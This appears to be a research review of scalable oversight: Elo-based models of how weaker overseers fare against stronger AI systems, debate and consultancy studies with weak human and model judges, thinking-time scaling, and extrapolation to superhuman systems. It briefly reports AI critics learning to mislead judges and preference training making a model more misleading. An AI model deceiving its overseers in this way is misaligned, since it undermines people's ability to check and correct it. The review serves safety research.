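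Nested oversight also requires the overseen model to serve as the next trusted overseer, and none of the games tests whether it can. Catching a Mafia member or finding a flaw in a program doesn't make the losing model trustworthy. Someone would still have to correct the model's behavior and check that the correction worked, but the formula counts a win as if both had been done.

Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability because they depend on which answers people like. Engels and colleagues say this is why a few models didn't fit the pattern in the counting game. It could be a bigger problem in games about deception, since training on preferences from the same website made Wen and colleagues' model more misleading. If a high Arena rating partly reflects persuasiveness, the horizontal axis mixes general ability with one of the skills the games are meant to measure.

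General ability may not predict skill at oversight well. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no detectable relationship between the capability of nine models and how far they fell short as safety monitors, although with so few models, only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

### From a success rate to a level of risk

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will eventually let the framework estimate the probability of losing control of a superhuman AI. They call this probability the Compton constant, after an apocryphal story in which the physicist Arthur Compton estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

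The risk also depends on how often developers have to rely on oversight. Suppose each attempt at oversight fails with probability $q$, and one failure means losing control permanently. The chance of still being in control after $k$ attempts is $(1-q)^k$. If developers make one attempt a month and 1% of attempts fail, that chance drops to one half after 69 months. Fewer attempts would reduce the risk even if oversight didn't improve.

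The four games are far from the standards that motivated the project. Under the Elo formula, an overseer would need a lead of 1,600 points in domain Elo to lose only one game in 10,000. To match that rate, a chain would need an even larger lead at each step, because the failure rates roughly add up. The two-step chain in the example has a lead of 200 points at each step and fails 42% of the time.

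Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and nobody seems to have published a replication or a refit with newer models. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between mismatched models, uses the framework as background. There is little published criticism. One reader of the forum post asked whether the success of debate would depend on how well a model resists deception. The results suggest that it would depend on how well the judge does, since success rose with the judge's ability and hardly changed with the debaters'.

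## Later experiments that varied the strength of the judge

A capability curve can predict how well oversight works only if pairs with the same gap, and overseers of similar strength, do about equally well. Since 2024, researchers have tested debate and alternative methods with many judges, and similar gaps have often produced very different results.

### Missing information and missing ability

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues made judges weaker than debaters by hiding the story that the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and two answers. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

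Khan and colleagues also widened the capability gap by strengthening the advisers without changing the judge. An adviser wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. As advisers grew more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

Kenton et al. tested whether debate still helps when the judge sees everything the debaters see. They ran nine tasks with four judge models, three of them weaker than the debaters. When only the debaters could read the article, debate beat answering unaided. When nothing was hidden, as in the mathematics and logic questions, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage. A debater can make up for a hidden text by quoting the right line, but it is harder to help a judge who can't follow the reasoning. Two judges equally far below a debater in Elo could therefore need different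 kinds of help.

### When a critic improves a weak judge's labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a judge who already has all the information. In its debates, a proposer solves a problem and defends its answer, and a critic decides whether to agree. A weaker judge then labels the answer correct or incorrect. The consultancy baseline omits the critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract pattern-finding.

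The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how many points higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Difference | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 |
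| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The first two pairings have almost the same gap on the same task, but debate helped one judge by 14.0 points and the other by a statistically insignificant 1.4. Simplifying the judge's instructions cut the larger gain to 7.3 points because it improved the judge's performance without a critic. The models, and therefore the gap, stayed the same.

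The gains depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic was clearly better at this in the three pairings that showed gains. It was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing, even though the Qwen critic solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge.

Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the three pairings that gained, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 91% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. It tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

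Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so these results can't show which condition matters or whether some other difference explains both. The pairings that gained were also the most capable.

In those three pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic. A developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly and gotten nearly the same labels. That would be fine with an honest critic, and these critics weren't rewarded for winning. But a judge is most useful when the critic might mislead it, as critics learned to do in the debate-training experiments.

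### Experts who can change their minds

A weak judge might do better if the experts settled the question between themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of strong models answer expert-level questions and kept 620 cases in which the two disagreed. In debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

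The judges averaged 19.6% alone, 49.2% after debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. When the two experts argued separately, without seeing each other's arguments, the judges averaged 57.0%, which was higher than after debate.

A simplified version of the paper's mathematics shows why the judge's strength matters less in disagreement resolution. Let $T$ be the share of discussions that end with both experts agreeing on the right answer, $D$ the share that end without agreement, and $q$ the judge's chance of picking the right answer when the experts disagree. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is

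$$A = T + qD$$

In debate, neither expert can switch, so $T = 0$, $D = 1$ and accuracy is $q$. In disagreement resolution, at most 4% of discussions ended without agreement, so replacing a judge who guesses between the two answers with a perfect one would add at most two percentage points to accuracy. Because accuracy rises with the judge's ability in debate but barely changes in disagreement resolution, a strong enough judge should do better with debate.

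Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges on each set of questions by their unaided scores. Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups.

This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the ranking covers only one pair of experts and depends on small differences. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini ranked below Gemma-3-4B because it got two fewer questions right out of 126. Yet disagreement resolution's advantage over debate was 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 15.9 for Gemma. The choice of experts had a larger effect than the judge's rank. Averaged across the two weaker judges, the advantage was 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts, and 21.3 with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

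A flat curve also offers limited reassurance, because GPT-4o-mini accepted the experts' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases and so did almost no checking of its own. The better expert in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, slightly more often than the judges. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. If both experts agreed on a wrong answer, dishonestly or by mistake, this judge would almost certainly accept it.

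### Advisers who optimize harder against a fixed judge

Another experiment kept the judge fixed and changed only how hard the advisers optimized against it. It reworked a test from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's original debate paper. The judge is a small neural network that sees four of the 36 squares in a picture and has to classify the picture. An adviser sees the whole picture, commits to one of ten classes and reveals squares to support it. The adviser chooses all four squares in consultancy, while in debate an opponent chooses two of them to lower the judge's confidence in the adviser's claim.

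The researchers adjusted the advisers' strength by ranking the possible choices and picking at random from the best few. Picking from all of them gives a very weak adviser, while always taking the top choice gives the strongest. They measured how often the adviser committed to the true class, since a developer would use the adviser's committed answer in practice.

The experiments used three image datasets, each in its original form and in a version without simple statistical cues. From the weakest adviser to the strongest, accuracy in consultancy fell on all six variants, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. In debate, the change ranged from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.8-point gain. With the strongest advisers, accuracy was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher in debate than in consultancy.

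Debate did little more than prevent this decline. At its best, it was only 2.9 points more accurate than an adviser who used randomly chosen squares. The opponent seems to have kept the adviser away from rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge, without helping the judge see much more.

Debate's advantage over consultancy mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the squares that advisers chose and showed it the adviser's claim. On handwritten digits, consultancy then reached 94.4% and the best version of debate 94.1%. On a harder set of clothing pictures, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%. How quickly consultancy deteriorates therefore depends on whether the judge has adapted to the adviser. A person who has never dealt with a highly persuasive system is probably more like the judge without this training.

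Random evidence may work unusually well with pictures, because four random squares usually point toward the right class, whereas four random sentences from a story would rarely answer a question about it.

### People and models judging the same kind of debate

Most of the judges in these experiments were models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 model judgments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten scientific or technological topics. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research and then gave up.

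Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again, without consulting outside sources. A separate group questioned a single consultant instead.

The main debate group improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Two more groups read debates and answered individually before a group discussion, and these individual answers provide a further test of debate. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

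| Group | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The main group's gain of 16.3 points is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit because that group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy is not clearly above 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. Across all 324 people who read a debate on the statement they were judging, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller but more certain, and the final accuracy is about three standard errors above 50%.

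The comparison with consultancy is less certain because the consultancy group had only 80 people. Their final accuracy was about ten points lower than in the combined debate groups, with a standard error of about six. But consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 while their accuracy fell slightly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar problem in conversations with language models. When people had little confidence in their own answer, true and false arguments persuaded them equally well.

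Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debate. Carro and colleagues found that people in the main debate and human-discussion groups were correct about 61% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. A developer could use such ratings to decide which judgments to recheck. This wasn't possible in Dissanayake and colleagues' study because the programmers were overconfident.

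Eight models then judged the same set of debates.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |
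| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did. The smaller models had more room to improve but got worse.

Much of that decline came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. An experimenter who always put the true side first would have concluded that debate helps Llama. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect in a similar test.

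To make room for improvement, Carro and colleagues also told half of the model judges to hold a true belief about the general topic and the other half to hold a false one. The five larger models then started at 50% to 54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.8 points from debate and GPT-4o gained 7.1, close to the ten points people gained. The other three changed by less than two points.

The instructed models still reacted differently from people who held the false belief. In the main debate group, those people improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. When told to hold the false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Models had instructions to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

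### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Researchers often use weak models in place of human judges because they cost less and come in many sizes. The results above show that these models can be very poor substitutes. Among the eight uninstructed models, those that started with lower accuracy generally lost more from debate. A straight line fitted to their results would predict a loss of nearly 40 points for a judge who started at 41%, but the people who started at that level gained 16 points.

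A model standing in for human judges should not only match their overall score but also have similar knowledge of the particular questions, and it shouldn't be swayed by the order of the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. This could explain why people and models both benefited from debate in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where neither could see the story. Models may be reasonable stand-ins in that setting but poor ones when the judge already has an opinion.

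The difference extends to groups, where adding copies of one model seems to help less than adding people. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers into majority votes of three, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. For majority votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant change, and using seven copies did not significantly improve the result.

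These conclusions come from only ten topics, and no outside expert checked the statements. The questions mostly tested factual knowledge, whereas oversight may require following long chains of reasoning. Some comparisons involve very few people. For example, only 32 people in the consultancy group began with a false belief about the general topic.

The capability gap is also only roughly defined. Carro and colleagues ranked the model judges using general benchmark scores and assumed that non-expert people were at a disadvantage. They didn't measure how well Claude Opus 4.5 itself answered the questions. They suggest debate may work best at intermediate gaps, because Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters and the small models too far below them. But they think the gap is widest for people, who still benefited from debate. They call the explanation tentative because they did not vary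 the gap directly.

The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't predict how accurate a judge will be. A capability curve applies to one protocol, one kind of gap and one kind of judge, and changing any of these can alter its slope or even its direction. Engels and colleagues fitted their debate curve using model judges, so it may not hold for people. Fitting a curve for human judges would require testing them against debaters of several strengths on questions where nothing is hidden. Carro and colleagues used a single debater model, which gives one point on the human curve.

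## How much capability extra time can buy: chess, science questions and research tasks

A time curve is measured in minutes and a capability curve in Elo points, so comparing them requires knowing how many Elo points a judge gains from having twice as long. Nobody seems to have measured this for oversight. Chess players have had both clocks and ratings for decades, so chess can at least show what such a relationship looks like.

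### Thinking time in chess

The simplest way to measure the rate is to play a chess engine against a copy of itself that has half as much time. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes such a match for the engine Stockfish 8, in which one copy had 90 seconds for 40 moves and the other had 45. Repeating the match with shorter and shorter limits gives relative ratings for a range of time limits. Each match needs many games, because after 100 games without draws the measured rating difference could easily be off by 70 points in either direction.

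In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a 2026 forum post, Blass gives the older figure for chess engines as about 70 Elo points per doubling of thinking time, enough for an engine to score 60% against a copy of itself with half the time. The gain depends heavily on how much computation the engine already has. Testers have reported about 300 points per doubling for engines with very little computation, but only about 30 after roughly ten doublings. For today's top engines, Blass puts the gain at almost zero.

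If an engine gains $G$ points per doubling of thinking time, it can make up a deficit of $\Delta$ points by thinking $2^{\Delta/G}$ times as long. At 70 points per doubling, making up a 200-point deficit takes about seven times the thinking time, and a 400-point deficit takes 52 times. At 30 points per doubling, the 400-point deficit takes about 10,000 times. These figures underestimate the time needed, because the gain per doubling shrinks as thinking time increases.

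Another poster in the same thread gives two reasons why the gain from extra time shrinks. An engine that already plays almost perfectly has little room to improve, and an engine that is searching deeper has fewer chances per minute to switch to a different move. Similarly, a judge could stop improving because the verdicts are already right, or because more time brings no new thoughts, in which case the verdicts may still be wrong.

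A rate is harder to calculate from human games, because a faster game usually hurries both players. Chabris and Hearst reported in 2003 that even grandmasters are more likely to blunder under time pressure. But if both players get worse by the same amount, neither rating changes. Fast games can still show whether time pressure narrows the gap between strong and weak players.

Psychologists expected the effect of time limits on the gap between strong and weak chess players to depend on what chess skill consists of. It combines slow processes, such as searching through possible moves, with fast ones, such as recognizing familiar patterns. How much each contributes is disputed, and Gobet replied to Chabris and Hearst on this question in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* looked at blitz games, which allow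 five minutes for the whole game, and argued that reducing the time for search should tend to equalize the players. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) tested the idea that strong players rely relatively heavily on fast processes, in which case time pressure should harm their play less than it harms weak players'.

Chess players' ratings at different speeds tend to be similar, but their ordinary ratings predict results less well as games get faster. If judges are like chess players, a short time limit would hide part of the difference between a strong judge and a weak one.

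To measure how much skill extra time can replace in people, an experimenter has to limit one player's time but not the other's. Simultaneous chess does this, because one player walks from board to board while each opponent can think the whole time. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played about six grandmasters at once than under tournament conditions. At the old rate for engines, having a sixth of the time would have lowered his rating by about 180 points. He had little time to look ahead, so presumably he relied on recognizing patterns. If so, an opponent without his store of patterns would have to search instead, which takes a lot of time.

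### Trading training for search

Board-game programs allow a more direct test of whether time can substitute for ability, because researchers control both how much a program trains and how far it searches. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The models used AlphaZero, in which a program learns by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide its search. Another program could play perfectly on all of these boards, so Jones set the rating of perfect play to zero.

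Between random play and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones then varied how many positions a trained model could search per move, from one to 512. A model with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well by searching about 15 times as many positions, and this trade-off held until the better-trained model was searching only one. Together, the two figures imply roughly 130 Elo points per doubling of search, nearly twice the old figure for chess.

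Jones was surprised by how easily search could substitute for training. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions. Similarly, a judge who spends longer on a single output only has to assess that output, which is a narrower task than studying the whole subject for years.

Later work supports the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago also rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, up to perfect play. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the slope that Jones measured stayed the same across board sizes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible formula to part of Jones's search curve and accurately predicted the rest.

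Jones also noticed that a model with twice as much compute as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the time, which is what happens in a much simpler game. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with $C_1$ draws beats a player with $C_2$ draws with probability

$$\frac{C_1}{C_1 + C_2}$$

A player with twice as many draws therefore wins two thirds of the games. This is worth about 120 Elo points per doubling, or exactly 400 points for ten times as many draws. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the 400-point figure as a reference for AI agents. An agent that gains less than this from ten times the compute uses it less efficiently than independent attempts would. Chess engines that gain 70 points per doubling gain only about 230 from a tenfold increase.

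The reference assumes that someone can tell which attempt is best. In Hex, the rules determine who has won, and a search that covered every continuation would play perfectly even with a badly trained network. In principle, then, all players can reach the same level, and the weaker ones just take longer. A judge who reaches ten verdicts on the same output has no such rules for choosing among them.

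### Half an hour per question with the web

A lot of time did not close the gap on GPQA, the science questions that Jiang and colleagues used with their weak judges. Experts wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web.

Rein and colleagues, who built the test, gave the questions to highly skilled people from outside each field, with unrestricted web access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) restates the results. The non-experts averaged more than 30 minutes per question and got 34% right. The experts, who held or were working toward a PhD in the field, got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Rescaled for guessing, as in the earlier QuALITY table, the scores are about 12 for the non-experts and 53 for the experts.

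Half an hour therefore helped the non-experts very little. This doesn't prove that they had a lower ceiling, because one average time gives only one point on the curve. Suppose their ceiling was 74% and they were only slow. With no initial delay, an exponential curve through 34% at 30 minutes would reach 65% after a little over four hours. Few developers would pay for four hours per answer, but it would count as an equivalent time. If their ceiling was 40%, they would not reach 65% however long they had.

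Equivalent time should include only the time spent on the judgment at hand, so that extra time is not confused with greater capability. A non-expert given five years could take a degree in chemistry and then answer the chemistry questions quickly, but the five years would have gone into training that carries over to other questions and makes that person a stronger judge. Shlegeris's premise that people could eventually understand any single action is much less useful if "eventually" includes time to earn a degree.

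The questions were also chosen to be extreme cases. In the hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, both experts had answered each of the 198 questions correctly and most non-experts had answered wrongly. Much of what a judge has to check is easier to look up than the answers to these questions. A judge can also start from an AI's answer and explanation, which could help or mislead the judge, while the non-experts had to find the answer themselves.

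GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions when the test came out. Current models score higher than the experts, so even a specialist is now less capable than the model on questions like these.

### Research tasks with budgets of hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested what happens when people and AI agents both get more time. Its 2024 benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended machine learning research tasks, scored by the quality of the result rather than as pass or fail. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. CodeSOTA's *RE-Bench* says that the agents of the time plateaued after about two hours while the experts kept improving.

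Which side was weaker depended on the time budget. The experts needed less than eight hours to match an agent's two-hour result. But the agents did not match the experts' 32-hour result when given the same 32 hours, and their performance had plateaued, so there was little reason to expect more time to help. An experiment that stopped at two hours would have ranked the agents above the experts, which is the wrong ranking for long projects.

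An hour also isn't equivalent for agents and people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. After two hours, an agent may have reached a point on its curve that a person reaches much later in the day.

The RE-Bench figures are now out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Public models' 50% time horizon has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months.

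A model's time horizon measures how long tasks take a skilled person. It doesn't show how long the model worked or whether more time would have helped. METR's data on an older model suggest that more time often wouldn't help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repeated attempts could help only with the rest.

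The human times are also uncertain because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for people who failed. The horizons rose by between 28% and 47%, but the doubling time barely changed. An experiment measuring equivalent time for judges would also have to decide how to account for failures. If half the weaker judges never find an error, the average time of the other half is a poor estimate of how long a weak judge needs.

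Models still trail people on some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks that METR tried. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Scoring arguments is close to what a judge does in a debate, and a model's 27-hour horizon on checkable work wouldn't have predicted the result.

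The closest thing to a measurement of equivalent time comes from a study of people working with AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

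This was a pilot on a single task, and it measured how much time the stronger group saved, not whether the weaker group could have caught up. People with Opus 4.6 would have needed about 14.5 hours to match what the Fable 5 group had achieved after eight if the ratio stayed constant, but they might never have matched it if their progress had started to level off.

### When an equivalent time exists

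Suppose a stronger judge has a time budget $t$ and reaches accuracy $A_s(t)$. A weaker judge has ceiling $a_w$ and rate $b_w$. Using the earlier speed-accuracy function with no delay, the weaker judge's equivalent time is

$$T = -\frac{1}{b_w}\ln\left(1 - \frac{A_s(t) - c}{a_w - c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. The logarithm has a value only if $A_s(t)$ is below $a_w$. So a weaker judge can match a stronger one at every budget only if its ceiling is at least as high. When the ceilings are equal, the formula reduces to $T = (b_s/b_w)\,t$, where $b_s$ is the stronger judge's rate, and the weaker judge always needs the same multiple of the stronger judge's time. Hex comes close to this case. In GPQA, half an hour left the non-experts so far behind that a lower ceiling is a serious possibility. In RE-Bench, the agents of 2024 had the faster start and apparently the lower ceiling.

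A judge with a lower ceiling can still match a stronger judge who has little time. The table shows the three hypothetical judges from the start, whose ceilings were 90%, 90% and 70%.

| Original judge's time | Original judge's accuracy | Time needed at half the rate | Time needed with a ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 58.8% | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 1.0 minutes | 65.7% | 2.0 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
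| 1.3 minutes | 69.1% | 2.6 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| 1.5 minutes | 71.1% | 3.0 minutes | Never |

For the judge with the lower ceiling, the multiple grows from 2.3 to 4.8 as the target gets harder, and beyond that no amount of extra time is enough. An experimenter who sees the multiple climb like this should suspect a lower ceiling, even before any judge visibly levels off. A single figure, such as METR's 1.8, can't show whether the multiple is climbing.

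Treating each right verdict as a win and each wrong one as a loss converts the same curve to the Elo scale. Going from one minute to two adds about 80 points to the original judge's rating in this game. Going from two minutes to four adds 102, from four to eight adds 72, and from eight to 16 adds only 13. A single figure for points gained per doubling would therefore be wrong for this judge at almost every time limit.

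These are points of domain Elo. Dividing them by the slope of the overseers' line in that game converts them to general Elo. With a slope of 0.5, a gain of 80 points from extra time equals 160 points of general Elo. Where the overseers' line is nearly flat, as in Engels and colleagues' code-review game, even a small gain from extra time would convert to a huge increase in the judge's general Elo. That increase would reflect how little general ability helps in the game more than how much time helps.

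### An experiment that would measure it

Measuring equivalent time in oversight would require an experiment that tests judges of several skill levels, each under several time limits. Three groups would be enough to start, such as beginners, intermediate programmers and professionals reviewing code. The experimenter should rank their ability with a separate, untimed test, since a timed one would also measure speed.

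A study needs at least four time limits, because the speed-accuracy function will usually fit any three points, and a fourth is needed to test whether it is wrong. For questions about a long story, the limits might be 1, 3, 10 and 30 minutes, ranging from enough time for a quick search to enough for a full reading.

Every group should judge the same questions and the same outputs, produced in advance by one version of one model. For each judge, researchers should randomly assign a time limit to each question, and no judge should see a question twice. Judges should also have to stay until the time is up, as people did in the council experiment. Otherwise, results under the longer limits will mostly reflect how soon judges get bored.

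If the weaker judges are only slower, and any initial delay is small, their curve will have the same shape as the stronger judges' curve on a logarithmic time scale, but will be further to the right. The horizontal distance between the curves shows how many times as long the weaker judges need. If the weaker judges have a lower ceiling, no sideways shift will make the curves match at the top.

Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose one group is 70% accurate and another 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments per condition has to be about

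$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75 - 0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

Three groups and four limits make 12 conditions, which would need 15,000 judgments. With the limits suggested above, these would take 2,750 hours of judges' time, about two thirds of it in the 30-minute conditions. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments in total, less than half the number needed for one condition.

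The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person aren't. If each person makes $m$ judgments in a condition and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 judgments per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the required number nearly doubles to about 2,440. Recruiting more people to make fewer judgments each would reduce this number.

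Scoring detection separately requires even more judgments, because only wrong outputs count towards the share of errors that judges catch. Telling a 70% catch rate from 75% takes 1,250 wrong outputs per condition, or 2,500 judgments if half the outputs are wrong. But judges who see an error half the time will be more suspicious than reviewers of a capable model. If one output in ten is wrong, each condition needs 12,500 judgments, for a total of 150,000.

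An experimenter can save some of this by fitting whole curves to the data from all time limits instead of comparing conditions two at a time. It also makes sense to collect more judgments at the longest limits, where a slow judge and a capped judge differ most, even though those judgments cost the most.

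## Whether the curves can be extended to superhuman systems

Even a large experiment of that kind would only measure existing judges and models. Developers most need to know how well oversight will work on systems nobody has built yet. To predict that from a fitted curve, they have to extend it past its last data point.

One reason to try extending the curves is that there is little else to go on. Engels and colleagues point out that experts disagree enormously about the chance of losing control of a superhuman AI. Yann LeCun thinks it is negligible, Dario Amodei has put it at 10% to 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. A fitted curve turns part of this disagreement into assumptions that people can test. It also gives an estimate of how often an oversight method fails, which is needed to compare the method with safety limits for other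 technologies, such as the limit Engels and colleagues cite for US aircraft of one fatality per 100,000 hours.

Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that much of the risk comes from early models only modestly smarter than people. If he is right, developers only need to extend the curves to capability gaps slightly wider than those they can measure now.

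### Beyond the measured range

Engels and colleagues' estimates for a 400-point gap were already extrapolations, because the largest gap between their models' Chatbot Arena ratings was 274 points, between Llama 3.2 3B (1,103) and a version of ChatGPT-4o (1,377). Only eight of the 91 pairings with a weaker overseer had a gap of more than 200 points.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an overseer and an equally capable adversary are evenly matched, and both lines have a slope of 1. Up to a gap of 274 points, the overseer's success follows the Elo formula. Beyond that gap, the adversary's skill might keep rising at the same rate, level off, or rise twice as fast.

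| Gap in general Elo | Same slope | Levels off after 274 points | Twice as steep after 274 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 274 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 17.1% | 4.6% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 17.1% | 0.05% |

The measured data would fit all three equally well.

In this game, the uncertainty hardly affects the decision, because a 17% win rate is also too low for any developer to rely on. It matters much more in a game that looks safe. If the overseer started with an 800-point lead, it would win 95% of games at a gap of 274 points. At a gap of 800 points, it would win 50% if the adversary's line continued and 95% if the line leveled off. Extending a curve is therefore more useful for rejecting an oversight method than for approving one.

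The forecast would be imprecise even if the line were straight. If 14 models were spaced like Engels and colleagues' and their ratings in the game typically fell about 50 points from the line, the 95% margin of error for the line would be about 63 points at the strongest model's rating. For an adversary 800 points above the weakest model, it would be about 255 points. With that margin, the 1.0% predicted in the example could be anywhere from 0.2% to 4%, even if the overseer's own rating were known exactly.

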